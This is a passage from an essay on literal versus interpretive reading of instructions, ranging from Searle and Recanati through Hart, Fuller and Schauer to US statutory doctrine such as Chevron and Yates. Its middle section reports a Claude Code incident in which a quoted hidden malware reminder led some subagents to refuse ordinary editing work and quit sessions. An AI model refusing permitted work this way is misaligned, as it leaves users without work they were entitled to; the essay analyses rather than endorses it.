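In the same paper, a customer orders a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard, and the waiter brings one sealed inside a block of hard plastic. The customer never mentioned plastic, but he could rightly complain that this was not what he ordered. Adding "and not in plastic" to the order would still not rule out a hamburger a mile wide. Searle argued that nobody could list all the assumptions behind such an order, because they have no definite number and stating any one of them relies on others, much as each of Wittgenstein's signposts could need another to explain it.

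"The Background of Meaning" (1980) applies the point to a single verb. Someone told to "cut the grass" who stabs the lawn with a knife has not done what he was told, and neither has someone told to "cut the cake" who drives a lawnmower over it. Searle denied that "cut" is ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because we could say without any pun that a machine cuts grass, cloth and cake. The word has one meaning throughout, and people know which kind of cutting to do because they know about lawns and cakes. He also imagined a farm that sells strips of turf, where a worker would obey "cut the grass" by slicing it much as one slices a cake.

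The turf farm example shows that wording alone doesn't make an instruction clear or unclear. "Cut the grass" is a clear order in a suburban garden and a clear order for a different job on the farm. The same words become unclear if the farmer also has a lawn in front of the house and the worker doesn't know which job the farmer has in mind.

A literalist can fairly reply that cases like Searle's floating cat are rare, and that people who share a background can rely on it without thinking about it. A literalism mandate could simply mean "take the words as everyone here takes them". On this view, Searle has described what followers need to have in common before they can obey an order, without showing that they must interpret it. But whoever writes the instruction then has to know that the follower shares the background. That is a safe assumption about a gardener who has worked on the same street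 for ten years, but a riskier one about a new employee or a piece of software.

### Whether a thin meaning is enough to act on

François Recanati, a French philosopher, built a general theory on cases like these in a book also called *Literal Meaning* (2004). On his view, contextualism, context helps determine what a speaker says with almost any sentence, not only those with words like "he" or "tomorrow". Hearers must fill in what such words refer to before the sentence has a definite meaning. The grammar doesn't require them to add anything to "cut", but they still adjust its meaning to fit lawns or cakes.

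Recanati argued that hearers usually make these adjustments without being aware of them. When a waitress says that the ham sandwich has left without paying, her colleague immediately thinks of a customer. According to Recanati, he doesn't first picture a sandwich walking out and then reject the idea. He adopts the reading that comes most easily to mind, and the more literal one may never occur to him. Contextualism therefore supports only premise 3 of the argument against the ban, because the words don't determine the reading by themselves. It doesn't support premise 5, because the colleague reaches his reading without comparing it with another.

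Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore defended the rival view, semantic minimalism, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They let context fix what a short list of words refers to, such as "I", "that" and "today", but hold that a sentence otherwise keeps the same thin meaning whenever anyone uses it. "The cat is on the mat" means that the cat is on the mat, in a kitchen or in deep space. They leave the question of what it takes for one thing to be on another to metaphysics, not to a theory of language. One of their main arguments is that people constantly report each other's words to listeners who don't share the original context. A gardener can tell his wife that his employer asked him to cut the grass, and she understands the report even if she has never seen the garden. If meaning shifted with every change of background, they argue, it would be a miracle that such reports succeed.

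Emma Borg, in *Minimal Semantics* (2004), added a reason to think that Searle's examples prove less than they seem to. Someone can know what would make a sentence true without being able to tell whether it is true in a strange case. A person can understand "The cat is on the mat" perfectly and still be stumped by the floating cat. Borg also holds that people can work out the thin meaning from vocabulary and grammar alone, without guessing what the speaker has in mind, which would support the case for requiring literalism.

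Minimalism may well be right about language, but it doesn't give followers enough to act on. If "cut the grass" requires only that somebody cut the grass in some way, a man who stabs the lawn with a knife has obeyed it. The minimalists Cappelen and Lepore hold that a speaker says many things with one sentence besides its thin meaning, and Borg, also a minimalist, accepts that the thin meaning is often not what the speaker is trying to get across. Minimalists and contextualists disagree mostly about which part of what a speaker conveys should be called the meaning of the sentence, which doesn't matter to an employer who wanted the lawn mowed.

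The thin meaning could still be useful for sorting, which is the subject of premise 3. Suppose a company tells its agent to treat an instruction as clear if vocabulary and grammar give it exactly one thin meaning, and as unclear otherwise. The agent could apply this test without considering what anyone plausibly meant. But this is the mechanical sorting that raises false alarms and classes the cotton contract as clear, and it would also class "cut the grass" as clear on the turf farm. So a defender of the ban can make premise 3 false by defining "clear" this way, just as a critic can make premise 5 true by defining "interpreting" broadly. Under the resulting ban, the agent refers many harmless instructions and carries out some dangerous ones. If "clear" is supposed to mean "safe to act on without asking", vocabulary and grammar don't determine whether an instruction is clear.

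Literal meaning still rules out a great deal, even where it leaves several actions open. No background turns "cut the grass" into an order to water it, and an agent that waters the lawn has gone wrong on any theory. Lawyers who defend literal meaning have mostly had this more modest role in mind.

### Vehicles, sleepers and the head nurse

In his 1958 article "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals", Hart used a rule against vehicles in the park to illustrate his claim that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. He put cars in the core of "vehicle", and bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes in the penumbra. He also pointed out that the facts of a case do not come already labelled for a judge to read off. On this view, the words settle many instructions but leave borderline cases open, which is roughly what a sensible literalist believes.

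Fuller used the example of a truck mounted as a war memorial to challenge the idea that a rule has a core of cases it clearly covers. If Marmor is right that one can know the truck is a vehicle and still question whether the ban should apply to it, a literalist park keeper has no difficulty with the case. He keeps the truck out and tells the people who want the memorial to ask the council for an exemption.

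Fuller's reply to Hart also contains a rule that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but Fuller thought no sensible judge would fine him and let the other man go. Again the literalist can say that the judge would have understood the rule perfectly well, and that it is a bad rule.

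A less famous example of Fuller's is a stronger objection to literalism. He asked readers to consider an unfinished rule, "All improvements must be promptly reported to". The improvements are in patients' health if the rule ends with "the head nurse", and in buildings if it ends with "the town planning authority". Readers learn very little from the word "improvements" until they know what the rule is about. In the truck example, the purpose conflicts with a literal meaning that readers already have, but here they need some idea of the purpose to reach a definite meaning at all. They can connect "head nurse" with patients only if they know what nurses do, which is a problem for the literalist reply that the added words supply the meaning and nobody has to look outside the text.

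Schauer gave perhaps the best defence of following the words anyway, chiefly in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He described a rule as a generalisation that people have agreed to stick to. Every generalisation covers some cases its purpose doesn't, and misses others that its purpose does cover. A follower who drops the rule whenever it conflicts with its purpose is treating it as advice. Schauer knew that sticking to the words produces bad results in particular cases, but thought it could still be worthwhile when the follower's own judgement is likely to produce worse ones. A keeper who turns away the memorial makes one silly decision, but if he could decide for himself which vehicles suit the park's purposes, he might make hundreds, and visitors would no longer know which vehicles were allowed.

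Schauer's defence requires words to carry meaning apart from what a particular author wanted. He observed that if shells wash up on a beach in the shape of the letters C, A and T, an English speaker thinks of a small pet and not of a frog, even though nobody meant anything by them. Schauer accepted that this meaning depends on what speakers of a language share, so his view is compatible with Searle's up to a point. A mandate can let the follower use the background that every competent speaker has but forbid theories about the particular author's aims.

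That is the most defensible version of literalism, but the line is hard to hold in practice. It is common knowledge that people cut lawns to keep them short, but this is also a belief about why the employer gave the order. In its general advice on writing prompts, Anthropic tells users to cross the line deliberately. It considers an order never to use ellipses more effective if the user explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. The model can then generalise from the explanation, and might also leave out emoji, which the order never mentioned. Fuller would approve, and Schauer would want to know how well the model draws conclusions from reasons before allowing it to do so.

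### A literal model and a hidden reminder

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results with Claude Opus 4.7, partly because the earlier models had sometimes skipped parts of an instruction, and it advised customers to adjust their prompts. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the model as handling ambiguity better than its predecessor and needing less direction on ambiguous tasks. It also recommends that users state their intent, constraints and criteria for success in the first message, as they would when delegating to a capable engineer. Anthropic asks for this background and expects the model to use it, so "literal" in this sense can't mean ignoring everything except the words.

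According to Anthropic's guide to the next version, Opus 4.8, a model told to report only high-severity bugs may investigate the code as thoroughly as before, find the minor bugs and leave them out of its report. This follows the instruction, but a company that wrote the prompt for a model that followed instructions less literally could conclude that the new one is worse at finding bugs. The guide recommends replacing words such as "important" with a concrete threshold, for instance any bug that could cause a test to fail. Even the literal model had to decide where "high-severity" begins, because the phrase is vague and the prompt didn't define it.

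The guide also promises that the model will not silently carry an instruction from one item to another. But suppose a user types "make the heading bold" in a document with nine headings. A model that changes only the first has still chosen a scope for the instruction, the narrowest one. This default is reasonable and predictable, but it doesn't follow from the words "the heading".

A similar phrase caused trouble in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code can hand parts of a job to subagents, separate model instances that report back to the main session. Whenever an agent read a file, the software added a hidden reminder. As quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, the reminder told the agent to consider whether the file was malware, and said that it could and should analyse malware. It continued, "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." A last sentence allowed the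 agent to keep analysing existing code, writing reports and answering questions about what the code does.

One user described the result in a GitHub bug report for Claude Code (issue 49363). The user was running version 2.1.111, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 16 April. Of five subagents given ordinary editing work, two finished and three refused to make the edits. The main session took the order to apply only to malware. One of the subagents that refused said the order was unconditional. Another said the wording was ambiguous but still followed it literally.

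This is one user's report about five subagents, so the three-to-two split doesn't show how often such refusals happened, but other evidence confirms that they did. In the Hacker News thread *Regression*, a user of a related Anthropic product complained that agents would find that a file was not malware, conclude that they were forbidden to write any code, and quit, leaving the user to pay for the session. Another commenter told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files. About two weeks after the bug report, Anthropic removed the reminder in version 2.1.126, acknowledging that it could cause "spurious refusals" on "legacy models".

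The phrase "legacy models" makes it risky to blame the refusals on the literalism of Opus 4.7. In version 2.1.117, Anthropic also fixed a bug in which subagents running a different model from the main agent wrongly flagged file reads with a malware warning. The release note doesn't connect this bug to issue 49363. If it was the cause, the subagents and the main session may have disagreed because they were different models, rather than because one model took the same words two ways. The bug alone would not explain why some subagents refused and others carried on.

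### What "the code" refers to

A subagent could not have refused based on the words alone, because they don't identify any code. "The code" is a definite description, and a reader has to know which code it refers to. In Bertrand Russell's classic analysis (1905), a phrase of the form "the so-and-so" requires that exactly one so-and-so exists, but there are billions of pieces of code in the world. A follower that kept strictly to the barest literal meaning would therefore conclude that the order referred to nothing, and could go on editing.

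Nobody took the order that way. "The code" could mean the malware that the reminder had just mentioned, which is how the main session took it. It could also mean the contents of whatever file the agent had just opened, or all the code in the project, which seems to be how the agents that refused to write any code understood it. Each reading adds something that the phrase leaves out, and the malware reading adds no more than the others.

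The order has no condition attached, which supports the wider readings. The Hacker News commenter who quoted the reminder pointed out that it contains no "if", and thought the wording should obviously stop an agent from changing any code after reading a file. That is a fair point about the sentence in isolation, but the sentences around it favour the narrow reading. The reminder begins with an instruction to consider whether the file is malware, which would be pointless if the answer made no difference. The word "but" contrasts the order with the permission just before it, which concerns analysing malware. An agent could notice all this by reading the reminder as a whole, without any theory about what Anthropic wanted, and most literalists would expect that much.

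Anthropic's descriptions of literalism support opposite readings of this reminder. A model that takes each sentence exactly as written, adding no unstated conditions, will tend to refuse every edit. A model that doesn't carry an instruction over from one item to another will tend to apply a rule about malware only to malware. A developer who wanted a more literal agent would have to specify which kind of literalism they meant, because for this reminder the choice determines whether the agent does any work.

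Human readers also disagreed. Another commenter in the same thread called the refusals a failure of reading comprehension, and compared Claude to the shopper in an old joke who is told to get a gallon of milk and, if the shop has eggs, to get a dozen. He comes home with twelve gallons of milk. The shopper was interpreting, although the joke is usually taken to be about literal-mindedness. "A dozen" has no noun after it, and he supplied "gallons of milk" just as other people supply "eggs". The commenter also blamed Anthropic for setting a reading test every time an agent opened a file, when a bias towards safety would push it to the wrong answer. If disagreement among ordinary readers is the test of ambiguity, the reminder was ambiguous, even though one side found it clear.

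The proposed repair is to make the order conditional. The commenter who noticed the missing "if" contrasted the reminder with "If you suspect it is malware, you must refuse". In this version, refusal depends on what the agent finds, and "it" refers to the file the agent has just read, so the agent no longer has to work out which code the rule concerns. An agent that finds an ordinary billing program can make the edit.

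The new wording still leaves the agent with decisions to make. "Malware" has borderline cases, just as "vehicle" does. One commenter on Hacker News wanted Claude Code to be able to write tests containing mild exploits, since that is one way to find out whether a program is secure. Such a test attacks software in order to protect it. The word "suspect" also leaves open how strong a suspicion has to be. And if a user asks the agent to disable the harmful part of a virus, it is not obvious whether that counts as improving the code. The conditional wording is still a large improvement, because it replaces an ambiguity that stopped ordinary work with vagueness that matters only in borderline cases.

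### Where the first reading came from

The subagent that called the rule unconditional looks like the follower that never checks, which escaped premise 1 by acting on the first reading it formed. But if the rule's wording doesn't specify which code it covers, the subagent must have got that part of its reading from something else.

Recanati's account of the ham sandwich suggests how an agent could settle on a reading without noticing any doubt. The colleague takes "the ham sandwich" to mean the customer because years in restaurants have made that reading easy to reach. For a language model, training corresponds to the years in restaurants, and the other text it has received corresponds to the evening's events. An agent's own explanation of a refusal is weak evidence of what caused it, so "the rule is unconditional" may describe the reading the agent ended up with better than the process that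 led there. Either way, the agent could be sincere in reporting no doubt.

Anthropic's guidance contains better evidence that the follower contributes to the reading. It in effect warns customers that the same prompt can produce different results with a different model. Some of that difference comes from older models ignoring parts of their instructions, which is disobedience rather than a different reading. But Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is more literal at lower effort levels. The effort setting controls how much work the model puts into a task, and users lower it to save time and money. A customer who does this could change how the model interprets a prompt without editing it.

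The surrounding text matters too. A subagent typically starts with a short task description and sees little of the earlier conversation, whereas the main session has the user's requests in its context. Anthropic suggests testing a prompt on a colleague who has minimal context, because a prompt that would confuse the colleague will also confuse Claude. A new subagent has similarly little context. This could explain why the main session found the narrow reading and several subagents didn't, although a possible difference in models could explain it as well. The two subagents that finished might have read different files, received clearer tasks, or been lucky, since models generate their answers partly at random.

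The subagents that finished could also have been followers that never check. Perhaps they read the order as being about malware from the start and never considered a wider reading. If so, they were no more careful than the one that read the rule as unconditional. Their user was happier with them, but "follow the words and do not interpret" would not have given either kind of agent a reason to change its behaviour, because each would already have been following the words as it understood them. A person who wants the narrow reading every time has to change what produces the first reading, by adding the missing condition, giving the reason for the rule or choosing a different model.

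The subagent that called the wording ambiguous is a different sort of follower because, if its explanation is accurate, it saw that the order might cover only malware or might cover everything. Resolving doubts in favour of the stricter reading is a sensible policy for an agent that may be handling malware, and a developer could have made it a fixed default, but the reminder set no such default. The subagent distinguished two readings and chose between them, which is interpretation in the narrow sense, but it described the result as going by the words alone.

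## Legal rules that depend on whether a text is clear

The subagent that saw two readings and picked the stricter one could say it was following the words, and nobody made it explain further. A judge in the same position usually has to give reasons. American courts have long had rules that apply only when a text is unclear. To apply one, a judge has to say in a published opinion whether the text is clear, sometimes in reply to a colleague who disagrees. Few other instruction followers leave such a good record of how they decide whether a text is ambiguous.

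### How a judge applies the plain meaning rule

Textualism is the view that judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words, not the lawmakers' unenacted aims. Its best-known advocate was Antonin Scalia, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016. Textualists disagree with other judges most sharply over legislative history, meaning a bill's committee reports, speeches and earlier drafts. A judge who cares most about the lawmakers' purpose will always want to see this material, but a strict textualist never uses it to find a statute's meaning, because Congress voted on the bill and not on the reports.

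The plain meaning rule, which admits legislative history only when the text is unclear, is a compromise between these positions. American courts inherited the idea from England. *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* quotes an old English formula under which judges look for Parliament's intent but treat the words as enough when they are "precise and unambiguous". In 1805, Chief Justice John Marshall similarly thought that plain words left nothing to construe, but that a judge faced with ambiguity would use anything that might help.

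A judge starts by reading the provision, with the help of a dictionary, the rules of grammar and the rest of the statute. She then decides whether its meaning is plain. If it is, she applies it and refuses to consider the committee reports. If it isn't, she uses the reports to help decide the case. Samaha (2018) calls this arrangement lexical ordering, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

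The Supreme Court has used the same pattern to exclude much more than legislative history. *The (Not So) Plain Meaning Rule* (Baude and Doerfler, 2017) collects examples. In one case, the justices declined to weigh the government's arguments about costly litigation because the statute was not ambiguous. In another, they set aside thirty years of lower-court practice for the same reason. Baude and Doerfler also point out that "plain" is itself ambiguous, since it can mean ordinary, as in "plain vanilla", or obvious, as in "plain to view". The rule depends on the second sense. A word's ordinary meaning can be unobvious in a particular case, so a judge who has found it hasn't yet shown that the text is clear.

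The rule also assumes that a judge can tell the text apart from outside evidence. Baude and Doerfler imagine a notice that reads "No police officers are permitted". On its own, it seems to tell the police to stay away. Under the heading "Costume restrictions for Halloween party", it probably tells guests what not to wear. A judge who counted the heading as outside evidence would find the notice clear and so would never consider the heading.

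### A fish as a tangible object

The Supreme Court had almost exactly this argument about headings in *Yates v. United States* (2015). John Yates captained a fishing boat. An officer found undersized red grouper on board and told Yates to bring them back to port, but the fish were thrown overboard. Prosecutors charged Yates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress had passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. One section makes it a crime to destroy or conceal "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

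Yates won by five votes to four, but the five justices did not all agree on their reasons. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for four of them, limited "tangible object" to things used to record or preserve information, as SCOTUSblog reported, which would include a hard drive but not a grouper. She accepted that words usually carry their dictionary meaning but held that their meaning can vary with context. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, wrote that the phrase does not make a fish, an antelope or an oil derrick "spring to mind", according to the New York Times.

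Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the other four, thought the words were clear. Lowering the Bar's *A Fish Is a Tangible Object, You Say?* (2015) reproduces her footnote, which defines a fish as a discrete thing with physical form and cites Dr. Seuss's *One Fish Two Fish Red Fish Blue Fish*.

The justices also disagreed about whether they could use the headings. The section's caption mentions the falsification of "records", and the title of the part of the Act it came from mentions "documents", but neither mentions objects. Ginsburg's group took this as a sign that Congress meant the text narrowly, and Alito said the caption had influenced him too. Kagan answered that a heading cannot limit the plain meaning of a text. Each side was consistent, because the words "any tangible object" will probably seem clear to a reader who starts with them but may not to one who starts with the headings.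 The plain meaning rule can't settle which side is right, since it lets judges use the headings only after they have decided whether the text is clear.

The justices disagreed about whether "tangible object", a very general phrase at the end of a list about paperwork, covers everything it could cover. This isn't the usual kind of ambiguity, since nobody on the Court thought the phrase had two dictionary meanings, as "bank" does. It is closer to the trouble with "cut the grass" on a turf farm. Yet a great deal depended on whether the justices called this doubt. Ginsburg's opinion also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Yates v. United States* describes lenity as a way to deal with any doubt that remained after the other tools. Like other fixed defaults, lenity applies only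 when there is doubt, so it doesn't help a defendant whose judge has none.

The justices' preferences don't fully explain their votes. Kagan thought the statute too harsh and too broad, but still concluded that it covered the fish. Scalia and Clarence Thomas, two of the Court's most conservative members, joined her dissent, while Chief Justice John Roberts joined Ginsburg's opinion. One case can't show that judges' preferences have no effect on what they find clear, but it does show that a judge can find a statute clear even when she dislikes what it says.

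### When doubt changes who decides

Under the plain meaning rule, a finding of ambiguity lets in more evidence, but under another rule, which lasted forty years, it took the decision away from the judge. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court had to decide what "stationary source" meant in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to let states treat a group of polluting devices at an industrial site as a single source, as though they were under one bubble. The Court approved, and set out a method that courts then used whenever a federal agency had interpreted a statute it administered.

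The method had two steps. A judge first used the ordinary tools for reading statutes to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If Congress's intent was clear, the judge applied it and the agency's opinion didn't matter. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge then had to accept any permissible reading the agency gave, even if she would have read the statute differently.

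Ambiguity mattered so much at step one because the Court came to justify step two by presuming that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it. If the statute was clear, Congress had left the agency nothing to decide. This was a kind of referral ban on judges, except that they referred doubts to the agency rather than to Congress.

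The case that ended *Chevron* shows how much could depend on the first step. A federal agency wanted owners of Atlantic herring boats to pay for the observers who sometimes travel on board to collect data. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could reduce an owner's annual returns by as much as a fifth. The fisheries statute allowed the agency to require observers. It also required three other groups to pay for theirs, and capped the fees for two of them at 2 or 3 per cent of the value of the catch. It did not specify who should pay for observers on herring boats.

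The majority of the appeal panel in Washington found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" on this point, went to step two and deferred to the agency. Judge Justin Walker, on the same panel, thought the statute unambiguously gave the agency no such power, because Congress had made express rules for the others and said nothing about herring boats. In a parallel case, an appeal court in Boston upheld the agency's rule but declined to say whether it had done so at step one or step two. These judges had read the same provisions and heard similar arguments. In the Washington case, who would pay depended on whether the panel found the statute ambiguous.

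### How much doubt is enough

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, had complained about this for years as a judge on the Washington appeal court. Kavanaugh (2018), in *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, argues that judges have no agreed threshold for calling a text clear. He would call a statute clear if the arguments favoured one reading by about 60 to 40, whereas some colleagues seemed to require 90 to 10. Even if every judge adopted a threshold of 80 to 20, he says, they would have no way to measure whether a particular sentence met it.

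In a 2016 book review that Baude and Doerfler quote, Kavanaugh put his threshold for clarity at 65 to 35. In the later lecture he put it at "65/35 or 60/40". He meant the numbers only as a rough guide, but the change supports his complaint, since the law contains nothing he could have checked to see that he had changed the rule.

He also doubted that judges could keep their preferences out of the decision. The lawyers argue every issue in the same set of briefs, so a judge who is deciding whether the text is unclear enough to consider other evidence already knows what that evidence is. One of Kavanaugh's examples is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision on the health insurance mandate in the Affordable Care Act. By his account, five justices agreed that the mandate was best read as a legal command with a penalty, and that this reading made it unconstitutional. Roberts, one of the five, found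 the text ambiguous enough to adopt a different reading that would save the mandate, but the other four did not. The outcome of one of the most important cases in decades therefore depended on how much ambiguity was enough.

Kavanaugh proposes that judges stop asking whether a text is clear. A judge would instead find the best reading of the words in the context of the whole statute, even if it was only slightly better than the alternatives. She would then apply any settled presumption that might justify departing from that reading, such as the one against applying a statute to past conduct, and say so. Kavanaugh compares the current system to letting baseball umpires define their own strike zones, and he wants the rules of interpretation set in advance.

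Kavanaugh's remedy avoids premise 1 of the argument against bans on interpretation, because the judge no longer treats clear and unclear texts differently. The follower that never checks also avoids the premise, but it does so by never looking for a second reading, whereas Kavanaugh's judge always looks for one. This puts Kavanaugh unexpectedly close to Maciej Zieliński, who thought that everything needs interpreting. But the remedy gives up the ban on interpretation, because nobody can identify the best of several readings without comparing them.

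Kavanaugh was in the majority when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The Court relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" when they review what agencies do. To explain why the Court would not keep a precedent that lower courts had relied on for decades, Roberts also criticized *Chevron* for making deference depend on ambiguity. He wrote that ambiguity had "always evaded meaningful definition", and that one judge might find it everywhere while another never found it. Scalia had asked "How clear is clear?" in 1989, and Roberts thought the Court was no closer to an answer.

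The majority replaced the trigger with the premise that every statute has a single best meaning, however hard it is to find, and held that no other reading is permissible. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* calls this the decision's most important premise. The premise is easier to accept for ambiguity than for underspecification. A law that tells an agency to set "reasonable" limits on pollution may have one best meaning without fixing a number. The majority allowed for this by saying that the best reading of such a law may be that it gives the agency a choice, which courts must then respect. Judges therefore still have to decide whether a statute settles a question or leaves it to the agency, but doubt about its meaning is no longer enough to leave the question to the agency.

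Kagan's dissent defends ambiguity triggers by pointing out that they are found throughout American law. Courts look at evidence outside a contract only when the contract is ambiguous, and if doubt remains they read it against the party who drafted it. When a statute is ambiguous about lawsuits against the government, they read it in the government's favour. "Somehow everyone seems to get by," she wrote. She also predicted that judges who now argue about ambiguity would argue instead about how much "respect" an agency's view deserves, since the majority had kept that idea.

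Kagan cited research which found that judges agreed more often when they used *Chevron* than when they decided the question afresh. Roberts replied that this was no surprise, because judges who reach the second step usually agree that the agency wins. That is a good answer, since agreement about deferring does not show that judges agree about when a text is ambiguous. But someone who only wanted predictable outcomes might not mind why the judges agreed.

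### Why clear words should end the search

Baude and Doerfler's objection to the plain meaning rule would stand even if judges agreed about which texts are clear. They ask why a committee report should be worth reading only when the text is unclear. If a judge who calls a text clear means that she knows what it means, the report can do no harm, because she also knows that anything in it that suggests another meaning is misleading. If she means that no report could change her mind, reading it wastes time but is still harmless. The rule affects only a judge who is confident but could be persuaded, and they compare her refusal to read the report to wilful ignorance.

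The same reasoning is a problem for textualists who use the rule. A judge who believes that committee reports are more likely to mislead than to inform has no reason to trust them when the text is unclear, and would do better to rely on her best guess from the words.

Latent ambiguity strengthens the objection. If the judges in the cotton case had refused outside evidence until they found the contract unclear, they would never have heard about the second ship.

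Baude and Doerfler consider several ways to justify the rule. One is that it saves time. People hunting for a flat reject most of them from the advertisement and visit only the promising ones, and an overworked court could likewise read long committee reports only when the text is unclear. But saving time doesn't justify ignoring a heading, which takes seconds to read. The argument is also stronger for rejecting a flat without a visit than for signing a lease without one.

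Bias is a more interesting justification. One source might be right 90 per cent of the time, and another only 60 per cent of the time but so persuasive that people who consult it stop listening to the first. It would then make sense to consult the second source only when the first gave no clear answer. Baude and Doerfler suggest that the practical consequences of a ruling might be like the second source. A judge who has just read that her ruling will close a hospital may find it hard to consider the wording of the law calmly. They doubt that committee reports or headings affect judges as strongly.

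Baude and Doerfler think the rule can make judges harder to predict, although predictability is another possible argument for it. Suppose two judges favour the same reading from the text alone. One is 80 per cent sure, so she calls the text plain and stops there. The other is 54 per cent sure, so she consults the legislative history, which may persuade her of the opposite reading. Baude and Doerfler call the border between plain and not plain an "interpretive cliff", because a small difference in initial confidence can lead two judges who first favoured the same reading to opposite decisions.

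Doerfler's *How Clear is "Clear"?* (2023) defends some of these rules against criticism like Kavanaugh's and separates evidence rules from decision rules. An evidence rule, such as the plain meaning rule, controls what a judge may look at while working out what a statute means. A decision rule, such as lenity or *Chevron*, applies when the judge has looked at everything and is still unsure. Evidence rules usually make it harder to find the meaning, so they need a special justification. Decision rules need only a good reason to think that one kind of mistake, such as jailing someone for conduct that Congress never made a crime, is worse than another.

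On this account, calling a text clear means that it is clear enough for present purposes. Purposes differ, so it isn't a problem that judges have no universal threshold. An agent, for example, should want more certainty before deleting logs than before listing them. Doerfler says that when two judges disagree about how clear a text must be for a given rule, they are very often having an ordinary legal argument about the rule's purpose.

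This answers the first half of Kavanaugh's complaint well, but not the second. A judge who knows that lenity requires a high degree of clarity still has to decide how clear the statute is. Doerfler replies that nobody else has a better method. A judge who wants a particular result can plausibly call a likely reading "clearly correct", but she can just as easily call a slightly unlikely reading "more likely than not". If he is right, judges would still apply their own standards under the new rule, but to the question of which reading is more likely instead of whether the text is clear.

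### One reader's doubt and disagreement among readers

Part of the trouble is that lawyers often treat two tests of ambiguity as one: whether a single reader is in doubt, and whether readers disagree. The tests give different results when each reader finds the text clear but they understand it differently. Lawrence Solan, a lawyer and linguist, called this "pernicious ambiguity" in a 2004 article about contracts and statutes.

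Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson tested a likely cause in a 2008 study of how people interpret contracts. Baude and Doerfler report its finding that judges and ordinary people both overestimate how many others share their reading. A judge may therefore sincerely call language plain when only a minority of people understand it her way, and checking her own mind for doubts won't reveal the mistake.

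Counting every disagreement as ambiguity would be no better, because any litigant could then make a statute ambiguous by offering a different reading. Garner stresses that disagreement alone does not establish ambiguity. A test of disagreement has to be about what reasonable or ordinary readers would think, and a judge who applies it has to estimate this without asking them.

In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani compared the two tests in an experiment with nearly 1,000 law students. Some answers were about whether the student found a statute ambiguous, and others were about whether ordinary readers would disagree about it. According to the abstract, which appears in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), policy preferences biased the first kind of answer but not the second.

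This suggests that judges could reduce the bias by asking a different question, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a clarity trigger. But Baude and Doerfler report that in one case, students who were asked whether ordinary readers would disagree about the statute's meaning split almost evenly, with a 55 per cent chance of calling it ambiguous. Two followers with no stake in the outcome could therefore apply the better test to the same text and still disagree about whether it is clear.

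In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) followed this with a larger survey of over 1,500 law students, most in their first term. It asked about the best reading of a statute, not about whether the statute was ambiguous. One case came from a real prosecution in which the defendant had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. Federal law gives a longer sentence to anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. The students said which outcome they preferred as a matter of policy. They then tried to set that preference aside and said which reading fitted the text best.

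The students' readings still tended to follow their preferences, both when they gave their own view of the ordinary meaning and when they said what the drafters would have wanted. The influence was weaker when they said how ordinary readers would take the words. The students also tended to predict that a court would reach the result they liked, and the researchers found no similar way to reduce that tendency.

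These results count as much against Kavanaugh's proposal that judges look for the best reading as against the ambiguity trigger he wanted to replace. He relied on the 2010 experiment to argue that judgements about ambiguity are easily biased, but the 2011 survey found bias in judgements about the best reading too, roughly as Doerfler's argument would predict. Neither study tested judges. First-term students have had little practice in separating what the law is from what they would like it to be. Experienced judges may do better, or they may only be better at defending what they were inclined to say anyway. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because a student who finds that a law plainly covers a case may come to think that it should.

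### The textualist reply

A textualist can accept nearly all of this and still want a threshold. Many useful rules require judgement about when they apply. Doctors sometimes disagree about whether a patient is ill enough for hospital, but admitting patients on a whim would be much worse. Kagan's remark that everyone gets by supports the same point. Most statutes never come near the threshold because, as Frederick Schauer argued about easy cases, people seldom pay to litigate what is clear. The 4–4 split over the fish, with Alito in between, arose in one of the few disputes hard enough to reach the Supreme Court. Even in that case, nobody could have argued that a ledger was not a "record".

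The textualist's stronger point is that restricting a judge to the enacted text limits what she can offer in support of the result she wants, even if she is biased and even if "clear" has no definition. The legislative history of a major statute can run to thousands of pages, full of speeches by people who wanted different things. Judges have long compared using it to looking over a crowd and picking out your friends. A judge who may rely only on the enacted text has far less material to choose from, and her critics can check her argument against the same few sentences.

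Restricting the sources also helps judges with different politics reach the same answer. Schauer argued that the ordinary meaning of words is common ground for judges who agree about little else. It helps the public too, since a shopkeeper can read a statute, or pay a solicitor to read it, but can't be expected to search old committee reports for a remark that reverses its apparent meaning. The Congressional Research Service (2018) adds that if Congress knows how courts will read its words, it can draft with those methods in mind and leave less ambiguity.

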